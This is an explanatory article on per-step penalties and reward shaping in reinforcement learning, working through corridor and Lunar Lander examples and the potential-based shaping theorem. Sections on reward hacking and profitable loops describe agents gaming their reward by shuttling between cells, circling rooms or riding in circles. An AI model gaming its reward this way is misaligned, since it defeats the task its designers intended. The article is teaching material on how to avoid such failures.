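# Per-step penalties in reinforcement learning and the behaviour they produce

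## What a per-step penalty is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. A per-step penalty (step penalty for short) is a small negative reward that the agent receives at individual steps of a task, for example whenever it fires an engine, or at every step regardless of what it does. Designers add such penalties to encourage quick or economical behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a widely used simulation in which the agent steers a small craft down to a landing pad, the agent receives a small penalty at each step it fires an engine, a much larger reward for landing safely, and a much larger penalty for crashing.

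### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a wheeled robot stands in a corridor, four cells from a charging dock. The state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the cell the robot occupies. At each step the robot can take one of two actions, driving one cell towards the dock or waiting. Driving carries a penalty of 1, waiting carries none, and reaching the dock earns a reward of 10. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting cell until the robot docks.

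A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, such as "always drive". A policy can also give probabilities instead of a fixed choice, as in "toss a coin in every cell". The agent learns by changing its policy based on the rewards it receives. This kind of set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

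The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards. Most algorithms also discount, meaning that they multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. For an episode of T steps with rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, the return from the start is

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. Suppose the robot drives twice, waits once and then drives the last two cells:

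| Step | Action | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weighted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | drive | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | drive | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | wait | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | drive | −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| 5 | drive, dock | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0.6561 | 5.905 |
| Return | | 6 | | 3.276 |

Discounting takes 3.4 points off the 10 for docking, which comes last, but only 0.7 off the 4 points of driving penalties, most of which come earlier. Lowering γ therefore makes the same penalty larger relative to the docking reward. Discounting also makes the wait at step 3 affect the return. Without discounting, a robot that drove straight to the dock in four steps would also earn 6. At γ = 0.9 the direct run earns 3.85, so waiting lowers the return by nearly 0.6, even though it carries no penalty of its own.

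Discounting also keeps the total penalty finite in a task that never ends. Without it, a reward of −1 at every step adds up to minus infinity. With γ below 1, the sum is −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 at γ = 0.9 and −100 at γ = 0.99.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A state's value is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Many algorithms learn by estimating these values and then shifting the policy towards actions that lead to high-value states.

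### Four kinds of reward term

A reward function is usually a sum of several terms, of four kinds.

| Kind | When the agent receives it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action cost | on steps where it takes a certain action | −1 each time the corridor robot drives |
| Time cost | on every step, whatever it does | −1 for each step a robot spends inside a maze |
| Shaping reward | when it does something the designer takes for progress | +0.5 for each cell nearer to the dock |
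| Terminal reward | once, when the episode terminates | +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing |

Action costs and time costs are both step penalties, but only a time cost penalises idleness. Under the corridor's action cost, a robot that never moves has a return of 0. Under a time cost of 1 per step, the same robot loses 1 for every step the episode lasts, and the return of the five-step run in the table falls from 6 to 5 because waiting is now penalised as much as driving. In golf, the two costs are the same if each stroke is a step, since the score adds one point per stroke and the player can't let a step pass without taking one. Either cost can also vary from step to step. For example, a designer who wants a robot arm to move smoothly can penalise it at each step in proportion to how jerky the motion was.

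Reversing the sign of a time cost gives an alive bonus, a positive reward for every step on which the episode has not terminated. The classic case is pole balancing, where a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. A reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls makes the return equal to the number of steps survived. Another version of the task uses discounting and replaces the bonus with a penalty of 1 when the pole falls. A fall after K steps then contributes roughly −γ^K to the return, which shrinks towards zero the longer the pole stays up, so both versions favour balancing for as long as possible.

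The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "shaping" for training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted. When he and his colleagues taught a pigeon to bowl, they began by rewarding anything like a swipe at the ball, even a look at it. Researchers in reinforcement learning borrowed the word for extra rewards that guide a learner, often without gradually raising the standard as Skinner did.

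Extra reward terms can lead the agent away from the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures to terms that are not in the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The four kinds overlap. "Action cost", "time cost" and "terminal reward" describe when the agent receives a reward or penalty, while "shaping" describes why the designer added it. So a time cost whose only purpose is to speed up learning is also a shaping reward.

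### Real costs and learning aids

Some per-step penalties represent real losses, such as fuel, electricity, wear on a gearbox or a customer's waiting time, and put them on the same scale as the reward for the task. Others are only training aids. For example, a designer may care only whether a robot reaches its dock, but add a penalty because the agent learns faster with it or fails to learn without it.

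A per-step penalty can help a robot learn to escape a maze quickly. Suppose the robot earns +1 for getting out and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand then both give a return of 1, so once the robot can get out, training doesn't favour faster routes. A penalty of 1 per step gives faster escapes a higher return. It can also encourage exploration before the first escape. If the robot's value estimates start at zero, each fruitless step lowers the estimate for a cell it has visited, so cells it has not tried look better by comparison.

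The number −1 can be either sort of penalty. It reflects a real drawback of delay if somebody is waiting at the exit, and is a learning aid if nobody minds how long the robot takes.

The difference matters in practice once the penalty is large enough to change the best policy. If the penalty for each drive in the corridor rises from 1 to 3, again without discounting, the four drives incur a total penalty of 12 and docking earns a reward of 10. The trip then returns −2, while waiting in the first cell returns 0, so the best policy is to stay put. If 3 accurately reflects electricity and wear relative to the value of a docked robot, the trip isn't worth making, and the penalty has changed the best policy as it should. But if the designer chose 3 to make the robot hurry, staying put is a fault, because the penalty now prevents the task it was meant to speed up.

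Designers commonly use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve and put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Step penalties that serve as learning aids break this rule. Designers usually justify them on the fair grounds that when reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never reach it by chance and so have nothing to learn from. In practice, designers often set the penalty by trial and error, changing the reward whenever the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. The resulting penalty may partly reflect how undesirable each extra step is and partly serve as a learning aid, without the designer knowing how much it does of each.

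### How an episode ends

The total penalty depends on the number of steps, so how an episode ends matters a good deal. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or a robot's fall. Truncation is a cut-off from outside the task, typically a step limit that experimenters set so that episodes cannot run forever.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library that supplies Lunar Lander and many other standard tasks. The paper illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line heading for a wall, because the episode ends before the car would hit it. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race went on, so it drives more safely near the end but gives up some reward within the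 laps that count.

No rewards come after termination, so the value of a terminal state is 0. A truncated episode could have continued, so the algorithm should use its current estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing rewards. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

A step penalty lets us calculate the error from treating a step-limit cut-off as a termination. Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.9, and it waits in the first cell until the step limit ends the episode. Waiting forever is worth −10. On the last step, correct code adds the reward of −1 to 0.9 times the value of the cell, which gives −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, the same as on every earlier step. Code that treats the cut-off as a termination records only −1, a tenth of the true penalty for waiting. With a shorter step limit, these incorrect updates make up a larger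 share of the estimate.

This mistake used to be common. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, sent a single "done" signal for both endings and put the reason in a side channel that many programmers overlooked. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the library's maintainers report that only one of the top four tutorials Google returned in July 2022 for DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates values with a neural network, handled the two endings correctly. The error can also change what an agent learns to do. In an experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used a grid with two goals, an agent that did not bootstrap at the time limit failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time.

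Some time limits are part of the task. A contest that lasts exactly ninety seconds ends by termination, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the agent's observations must then include the time remaining. Otherwise the Markov assumption fails. For example, a corridor robot four cells from the dock should set off if it has fifty steps left, but if it has only two and driving is penalized, it should stay where it is.

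### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the corridor robot can reverse, and it earns a shaping reward of +0.5 for each cell it moves nearer to the dock, with no penalty for driving or for moving back. It can then shuttle between two cells until the episode ends and collect more reward than it would get for reaching the dock. The program has no bug in the ordinary sense. The robot learns to shuttle because training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, and this reward function rewards shuttling.

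With a driving penalty of 3, the robot gets the highest possible return, 0, by staying put. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on why the designer added the penalty. Staying put is correct if the penalty was meant to reflect how undesirable driving is, but it is a small case of reward hacking if the designer wanted the robot to reach the dock faster.

The outcome in such cases depends on the size of the penalty, the terminal reward, the discount factor and the length of the task. It also depends on the learning process, since an agent that improves by trial and error may settle on a policy much worse than the best one available. The practical question for anyone who writes a step penalty into a reward function is what the agent will learn to do under a penalty of a given size.

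## The lunar lander's reward, term by term

Lunar Lander is a two-dimensional simulation by the programmer Oleg Klimov. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push, and the landing pad is a flat stretch of ground between two flags. According to the environment's current documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the agent observes eight numbers at each step: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. It can do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire one of two small side engines that turn the craft.

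The agent takes only one action per step, so it can't brake and correct its tilt at the same time. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) had to replace this scheme for a two-player experiment in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side engines.

The simulation runs at 50 steps a second, one per frame, so a limit of 1,000 steps truncates the episode after 20 seconds. The episode terminates earlier if the craft's body touches the ground, the craft drifts off the left or right edge of the screen, or it comes to rest. The legs can touch the ground safely. Gymnasium counts an episode as a solution if its return is at least 200.

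Fuel is unlimited, and none of the eight numbers in the observation measures it. The only consequence of burning fuel is a lower reward. Published descriptions sometimes get this wrong. For example, *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), a paper on deep reinforcement learning, describes a lander that plummets when its fuel runs out.

The penalty for energy use was added in version 2 of the environment. Version 1 had already added points for leg contact and rescaled the reward to 200, so the 200-point standard seems to predate the engine penalties. The current version, version 3, has the same reward as version 2. According to Gymnasium's *Release Notes*, the version number changed because of two bug fixes, one to make runs repeatable and one to correct the optional wind.

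### The reward on an ordinary step

Most of the reward comes from changes in a potential, written Φ (phi), which is a score for the craft's present situation. The source file, *lunar_lander.py*, contains this formula:

Φ = −100·√(x² + y²) − 100·√(vx² + vy²) − 100·|tilt| + 10·(left leg down) + 10·(right leg down)

Here x and y are the craft's position relative to the pad, vx and vy are its velocities, and tilt is its angle from upright in radians. Each leg term is 1 when that leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Φ is highest, at 20, when the craft stands still and upright at the centre of the pad, and it falls as the craft gets further away, faster or more tilted.

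On every step except the last, the agent receives

reward = Φ(now) − Φ(one step ago) − 0.3·(main engine firing) − 0.03·(side engine firing)

Both engine penalties are action costs. In a second version of the environment, the agent sets the throttle, which runs from 50% to 100% whenever an engine is on, and the penalty scales with it. A side engine at 70% power therefore incurs a penalty of 0.021 points per frame, the figure Simmons and colleagues use.

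The agent can gain or lose points without firing an engine, which sometimes puzzles beginners. On an online course's forum, a user called toontalk asked why doing nothing on the first step had earned 1.10 points. Almost certainly, the random push at the start had sent the craft upwards and gravity was slowing it down. Another user replied that the craft had moved a little closer to the pad, but under the reward formula, a craft that is sinking at the start loses more points by picking up speed than it gains by getting lower, so its first idle step has a negative reward.

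The agent receives the change in Φ at each step, so without discounting these changes add up to the final Φ minus the starting Φ, whatever route the craft took. For example, if the craft tilts by 0.2 radians and then rights itself, it loses 20 points and gets them back. This is close to the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues studied, but it lacks their factor γ.

### The reward on the last step

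When an episode terminates, the reward for the last step is +100 if the craft has come to rest and −100 if it has crashed or left the screen. The code replaces the step's usual reward with this number. The description in the version 2 source file incorrectly calls it an "additional" reward, but Gymnasium's current documentation is correct.

Replacing the last step's usual reward, rather than adding to it, makes almost no difference to a landing, since a motionless craft has no change in Φ on that step. It matters in a crash because the craft loses its speed at once, which raises Φ sharply. Replacing the usual reward with −100 keeps the craft from being rewarded for this rise, which could otherwise give back up to 67 points to a craft that hit the pad at 5 units per second.

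An episode that reaches the 1,000-step limit gets neither the +100 nor the −100. The craft earns the +100 wherever it comes to rest, even on rough ground far from the flags.

### Exchange rates

All the terms are in points, so they can be compared directly. The table uses the simulation's units of length, in which the screen is 20 units wide and about 13 high. The position and speed figures apply to movement in one direction at a time.

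| Difference | Points | Main-engine frames at the same cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing instead of crashing | 200 | 667 |
| Fuel for a landing by the built-in pilot | about 30 | 100 |
| 1 unit per second of horizontal speed | 20 | 67 |
| 1 unit of height | 15 | 50 |
| 1 unit per second of vertical speed | 13.3 | 44 |
| 0.1 radian of tilt (5.7 degrees) | 10 | 33 |
| 1 unit of horizontal distance from the pad's centre | 10 | 33 |
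| One leg on the ground | 10 | 33 |
| One frame of a side engine | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The built-in pilot is a short hand-written controller in *lunar_lander.py* that programmers use for tests and demonstrations. According to a comment beside the engine penalties, the fuel for one of its landings takes about 30 points off the score, equivalent to 100 frames of the main engine if we ignore the side engines. A crash loses the lander as many points as 667 frames, or more than 13 seconds, of continuous burning. With the standard penalties, then, saving fuel within a normal descent could not make up for a crash.

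Scaling the observations produces penalty rates that a designer might not have chosen deliberately. The code scales horizontal and vertical speeds differently, so the reward penalises sideways drift one and a half times as much as descent at the same speed. It also penalises a unit of height one and a half times as much as a unit of sideways distance.

The penalty for firing the main engine is also small compared with the engine's immediate effect on Φ. Based on the file's figures for engine power and the craft's size and density, firing the main engine for one frame changes the craft's speed by about 0.35 units per second on average. If the craft is sinking straight down, this earns about 4.7 points through the speed term, while the engine penalty is only 0.3. The penalty therefore does very little to discourage braking.

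### Three episodes in full

The craft starts 9.4 units above its resting position on the pad, which is a height of 1.41 in the scaled units of the observations. Height alone therefore puts the starting Φ at −141. The table below shows three episodes that start from that point, with no random push and no discounting.

In the first case, the craft comes to rest upright at the centre of the pad and uses as much fuel as the built-in pilot. In the second, it uses the same amount of fuel and reaches the same place upright, but still sinking at 5 units per second. The legs touch first, which adds 20 points, then give way, and the body hits the pad. In the third, the agent never fires an engine and the craft falls freely, reaching about 13.7 units per second. The table leaves out any points in this third case for the legs touching just before the body.

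| | Soft landing | Hard crash | Free fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting Φ | −141 | −141 | −141 |
| Φ just before the last step | +20 | −47 | −183 |
| Change in Φ | +161 | +94 | −42 |
| Engine costs | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Last step | +100 | −100 | −100 |
| Return | 231 | −36 | −142 |

The soft landing and the hard crash differ by 267 points. The last step accounts for 200 of these, and the speed the craft still had when it crashed accounts for the other 67. The return is the sum of the change in Φ, the engine penalties and the last step's reward, and the engine penalties are the smallest part in both episodes.

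The gentler crash has a return 106 points higher than the free fall, even though the free fall saves 30 points of fuel. This difference helps an agent that has never landed, because it can improve gradually by crashing more gently.

Klimov estimated the reward for travelling from the top of the screen to the pad and stopping at about 100 to 140 points (*Source code for plangym.control.lunar_lander*, a copy of the environment's code in another library). The formula gives slightly more, 141 points for the height and another 20 for the legs.

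The random push can raise the figure further. It gives the craft a starting speed, which lowers the starting Φ by up to nearly 100 points, and the agent earns those points back when the craft stops. An episode that starts with a hard push can therefore score higher than one that starts with a gentle push and ends in the same landing, unless the penalty for the extra fuel cancels the gain. So a single score above or below 200 is a rough guide to how well the agent flew, and an average over many episodes is better.

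MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* lets readers break down a trained agent's reward in the same way. At each step, this variant of the environment returns four numbers instead of one: the outcome, the shaping reward, the main engine's fuel and the side engines' fuel.

### Which term produces which behaviour

**Aiming for the pad.** Only the distance term rewards the agent for landing between the flags. The pad extends 2 units either side of its centre, so a landing at its edge scores 20 points less than one in the middle. The soft landing from the table could be about 3 units from the centre, well outside the flags, and still score 200 if the ground there was level with the pad. Simmons and colleagues noticed that human players naturally aim between the flags, while the reward allows a landing anywhere. In their modified lander, they subtracted 25 points for landing just outside the pad, rising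 to 100 at the edge of the screen.

The speed term rewards braking as it happens, and the −100 for a crash penalises the agent at the end if it hasn't braked enough. The leg terms encourage the agent to keep the craft down once it has touched down, since it loses 10 points for each leg that leaves the ground. The +100 gives the agent a reason to stop moving completely, because it receives the reward only once the physics engine treats the craft as at rest.

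**Staying upright.** The tilt term does far more than the engine penalties to keep the craft upright. It takes 10 points for a tilt of 0.1 radian. A tilted craft also needs more fuel to stay up, because some of its thrust goes sideways, but at that angle the main engine needs only about 0.5% more fuel for the same lift. That adds 0.15 points to a descent with 30 points of engine penalties. At touchdown, contact with the body counts as a crash, so a craft that comes down at a steep angle risks hitting the ground with a corner of its body and losing 200 points.

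A good pilot needs to tilt during the flight, and the tilt term doesn't forbid it. The main engine pushes along the craft's own axis, so leaning is the main way to move sideways. The built-in pilot leans towards the pad by up to 0.4 radians, or about 22 degrees. A craft that leans this far loses 40 points and gets them back when it straightens up. Discounting makes the returned points worth less. At γ = 0.99, they are worth the equivalent of 24 if the craft straightens up a second later.

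The size of a term in the total reward doesn't show how much it affects the agent's decisions. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured this effect more directly in the version of the lander with adjustable throttle. They split the reward into nine terms: landing, crashing, the main engine, the side engines, position, velocity, angle and the two legs. Their agent learned a separate value estimate for each. They defined a term's influence as how much the direction in which training was pushing the agent's actions would change if they left that term out.

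Across ten training runs, position, velocity and angle had a large influence throughout. The crash penalty had a large influence at first but less later, which suggests that the agents first learned not to crash. The landing reward had no meaningful influence in the earliest part of training. Several other terms never had much influence, and the researchers suggested that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. They didn't name these terms, but the engine costs and the leg terms are the only ones their discussion doesn't account for.

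This is good evidence that the agent learns to fly mainly from the shaping terms, but weaker evidence about what would happen without the engine costs. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, their estimates describe the agent's current policy, and retraining with different weights could produce a different one.

The simulator gives the +100 landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the observations don't change in between. The agent can't tell whether the reward is one step away or many, so its predictions go wrong. Adding an observation for how long the craft had been still improved the predictions.

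The engine penalties mainly affect which successful landing the agent chooses, and the possible fuel saving is small. Gravity adds 0.2 units per second to the craft's downward speed on each frame, and the main engine removes about 0.35. A craft that starts and finishes at rest must lose all the speed that gravity gives it, so the main engine has to fire on about 57% of the frames in the air, however skilful the agent is. The fuel penalty for a vertical descent is therefore about 0.17 points per frame of flight, and the agent can reduce the total by coming down faster.

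The fastest safe descent is to fall freely for about 45 frames and then fire the main engine continuously for about 60, so that the craft stops just as it reaches the pad. This uses about 18 points of fuel, 12 fewer than the built-in pilot, though the calculation ignores the random push and the engine's random variation. Braking this late leaves very little room for error. A hard crash scores 267 points less than a soft landing, so the fuel saving is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than about one extra crash in every 22 landings. An agent that hasn't learned precise control does better to brake early, even though that uses more fuel.

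**Taking time.** The reward has no penalty for time itself. A craft waiting in the air loses points only for the fuel it burns, which comes to about 8.6 points a second when hovering at a constant height, or roughly 170 over a full 1,000-step episode. A craft waiting on the ground with its engines off loses nothing.

Discounting, if the training algorithm uses it, gives the agent another reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99, delaying an imminent +100 by two seconds reduces its value to 37% of the original, a loss of 63 points. Hovering for those two seconds incurs only 17 points in fuel penalties. An agent that lands promptly may therefore be responding more to the discount factor than to the engine penalties.

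## Theory: which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a score for each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to the next state s′. A policy that is optimal with the extra reward is then also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential and any environment, provided that Φ is zero where an episode ends.

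Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward without this form can make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows something more about the environment that rules this out. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but that rescales the reward instead of adding to it.

### Why the potential cancels out

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards have the discounted sum

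[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle of the episode appears twice with the same weight, once added and once subtracted, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the final potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this number, because it doesn't choose where the episode starts.

In the corridor example, let Φ be the negative of the number of cells to the dock, so it rises from −4 at the start to 0 at the dock. The table compares the added rewards at γ = 0.9 for a direct run and a run that waits at step 3.

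| Step | Weight | Direct run | Run with one wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 0.2 (wait) |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.0 (dock) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | | 1.0 (dock) |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 4 |

Both returns rise by exactly 4, the direct run's from 3.85 to 7.85 and the other's from 3.28 to 7.28, so the direct run is still better by 0.57.

The argument also holds when outcomes are random, because if every possible episode from a given start gains the same amount, so does the average return. Shaping therefore leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, which matters because trained agents rarely reach the optimum. A policy that falls one point short of the best with shaping also falls one point short without it.

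A change to the reward shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same constant if and only if the change is potential-based shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the "only if" direction.

### Profitable loops

Suppose a robot can go from room A to room B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Room C also has an exit, which ends the episode with a reward of 10. To guide the robot towards the exit, the designer adds 1 point each for going from A to B and from B to C, with no penalty for returning to A.

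Each lap now earns 2 points. At γ = 0.99, a robot in room C can leave for 10 points or keep circling for a discounted total of about 66. The added reward has therefore changed the best policy from leaving to circling forever. Ng and colleagues trace an actual case, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles, to the same cause.

A potential removes the gain from circling because the penalty for returning to A cancels the rewards added on the way to C. With Φ = 0 in room A, 1 in B and 2 in C, the three moves earn 0.99, 0.98 and −2, so a lap from A has a discounted total of zero. Taking the exit from C earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, while circling forever from C earns −2. The gap is 10 points, the same as with no added reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. A walker who returns to the starting point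 has no net change in height.

Loops also explain why no other form is safe everywhere. Ignoring discounting for simplicity, suppose the robot can get from any state to any other and the added rewards on every possible loop sum to zero. Any two routes from one state to another must then earn the same total added reward, because each forms a loop when joined to the same way back. The designer can therefore pick a reference state and define each other state's potential as the added reward collected on the way there.

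An added reward that doesn't come from a potential must have at least one loop of states around which it doesn't sum to zero. If the sum is positive, circling the loop is the best policy when the real rewards are small enough. If the sum is negative, the added reward can stop a patrol robot from making rounds that were worth making.

A badly designed bonus can leave the best behaviour unchanged in some environments. At γ = 0.9, circling from room C is worth only about 6.3 points, so the robot with this bonus still takes the exit.

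### Action costs are not potentials

A potential depends only on the state, so it can't always reproduce a penalty that depends on the agent's action. Suppose the corridor robot can drive backwards as well as forwards. Driving one cell forward and then one cell back leaves it where it started, as does waiting twice, so any potential adds the same total, (γ² − 1)Φ, in both cases. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 for each driving step lowers the return of the round trip by 1.9 but doesn't change the return of the two waits, and no choice of Φ can reproduce that difference.

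A penalty on actions can therefore change the best policy, as it did when a penalty of 3 for driving kept the robot away from its dock. This is intended when the penalty represents real fuel use, but a penalty added only to help learning might also change the best policy.

Bonuses at each step raise the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions generated by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay termination. The paper's generated rewards included penalties for stagnation and lacked the discount correction, so they were not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged either. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

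### The condition on terminal states

The sum in the proof ends with γ^T·Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state. The agent's actions affect where an episode ends, so this term can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first goal adds 100 + γ·10 to the return and entering the second adds γ·1,000, so an agent that maximises return will choose the second goal whenever γ is above about 0.1.

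The remedy is to set Φ to zero in any state where an episode ends. The shaping reward on the last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on that move, but this doesn't work because the states just before the two goals can have potentials that are just as unequal.

Grześ sets the potential Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential at a step limit, because the task itself has not ended. Keeping it works if the algorithm bootstraps from the state at the cut-off, because its value estimate for that state already has Φ subtracted, which cancels the Φ left over from shaping. An algorithm that counts no reward after the cut-off needs the potential set to zero to remove that leftover.

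In a task that never ends, a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.9 is potential-based shaping with Φ = 10 in every state, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. It lowers every policy's return by 10, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that can end, potential-based shaping would have to subtract 10 points on the last step, but the per-step penalty subtracts only 1. The penalty is therefore equivalent to potential-based shaping plus a 9-point bonus for ending the episode, whether in success or failure.

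### Shaping as a first guess

Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting well. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on these algorithms as adding Φ to their initial Q-values.

The proof compares two learners given the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second does not, but its Q-values start higher than the first's by Φ(s) in each state s. Each update moves a Q-value towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's reward. The second learner's higher starting values add the same amount to its correction, with γΦ(s′) coming from the next state's Q-value and −Φ(s) from the current one. So if the two learners' Q-values have changed by equal amounts so far, the next update also changes them equally.

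Suppose the robot drives one cell from the start of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, and each update covers half the gap between the old estimate and the new target. A shaped learner whose Q-values start at 0 receives −1 + 1.3 = 0.3 points and raises its estimate by 0.15. An unshaped learner's Q-values start at −4 in the first cell and −3 in the next. Its target is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, which also raises its estimate by 0.15, from −4 to −3.85.

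The Q-values of the two learners always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Almost all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values, so with these rules both learners behave identically. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning with a table of values, and it extends to related methods.

Shaping of this kind can speed up learning without redefining the task because it acts as an initial guess that learning gradually overwrites. The best guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. Ng and colleagues observed that this choice makes the optimal value of the shaped problem zero everywhere.

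Wiewiora points out that when initial Q-values are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time is polynomial.

### Other harmless changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller list of changes to a reward function and what each leaves unchanged. It studies how precisely an algorithm could infer a reward function from behaviour or human comparisons, but the results also apply to reward design.

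| Change to the reward | What it preserves |
| --- | --- |
| Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average | The value of every action |
| Potential-based shaping, with Φ = 0 in terminal states | The best policies, and "softmax" policies, which choose better actions with higher probability |
| Multiplying every reward by a positive number | The best policies, but not softmax policies, which become more or less random |
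| Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | The best policies |

The last row gives the widest class of reward changes that preserves the set of best policies. Skalse and colleagues define it using a new value function, Ψ. The expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) must equal Ψ(s) for every action that was best under the original reward, and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Checking this requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

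Some action penalties leave the best policy unchanged even though they are not potentials. In the four-cell corridor at γ = 0.9, raising the driving penalty from 1 to 2 reduces the return for a direct run from 3.85 to 0.41, but driving is still better than waiting. If the corridor is one cell longer, the same increase reduces the return from 2.47 to −1.63, and waiting becomes better. The theorem's "no other form" refers to guarantees that hold in every environment, so a designer who knows the environment well can safely use other rewards.

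### The same optimum can be harder to learn

The theorem covers the best policy but not how an agent learns it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this learning process in 160 training runs with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Their agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal and could see only nearby cells. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward.

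Two potentials were tested in the lava task, both of which leave the best policy unchanged in theory. Agents given a potential based on the shortest walkable path learned faster than agents with no shaping, although the result was borderline for the larger of two fields of view. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit.

Both potentials increased deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of early episodes without shaping ended in lava, compared with 28.9% for the path-based potential and 53.3% for the straight-line one. The terminal condition probably explains this. The potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into lava raised Φ to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 points from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The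 shaping rewards balance out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent still has to learn this.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise retreat. An agent can collect this bonus repeatedly by moving away from the goal and back again, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

Another of their results concerns the factor γ. They split the shaping reward into two parts:

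γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets rewards progress. When Φ is negative, the rest is a small positive reward at every step, even if the agent stands still. In a task with the smaller view and walls instead of lava, 3 of the 10 agents with the path-based potential got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out gave more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal.

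The per-step reward seemed to be causing the failures, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by a constant to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of 10 agents still failed, compared with none without shaping, and the cause remains unknown. The tasks were small and used one set of training parameters, so the failure rates may not carry over to other settings.

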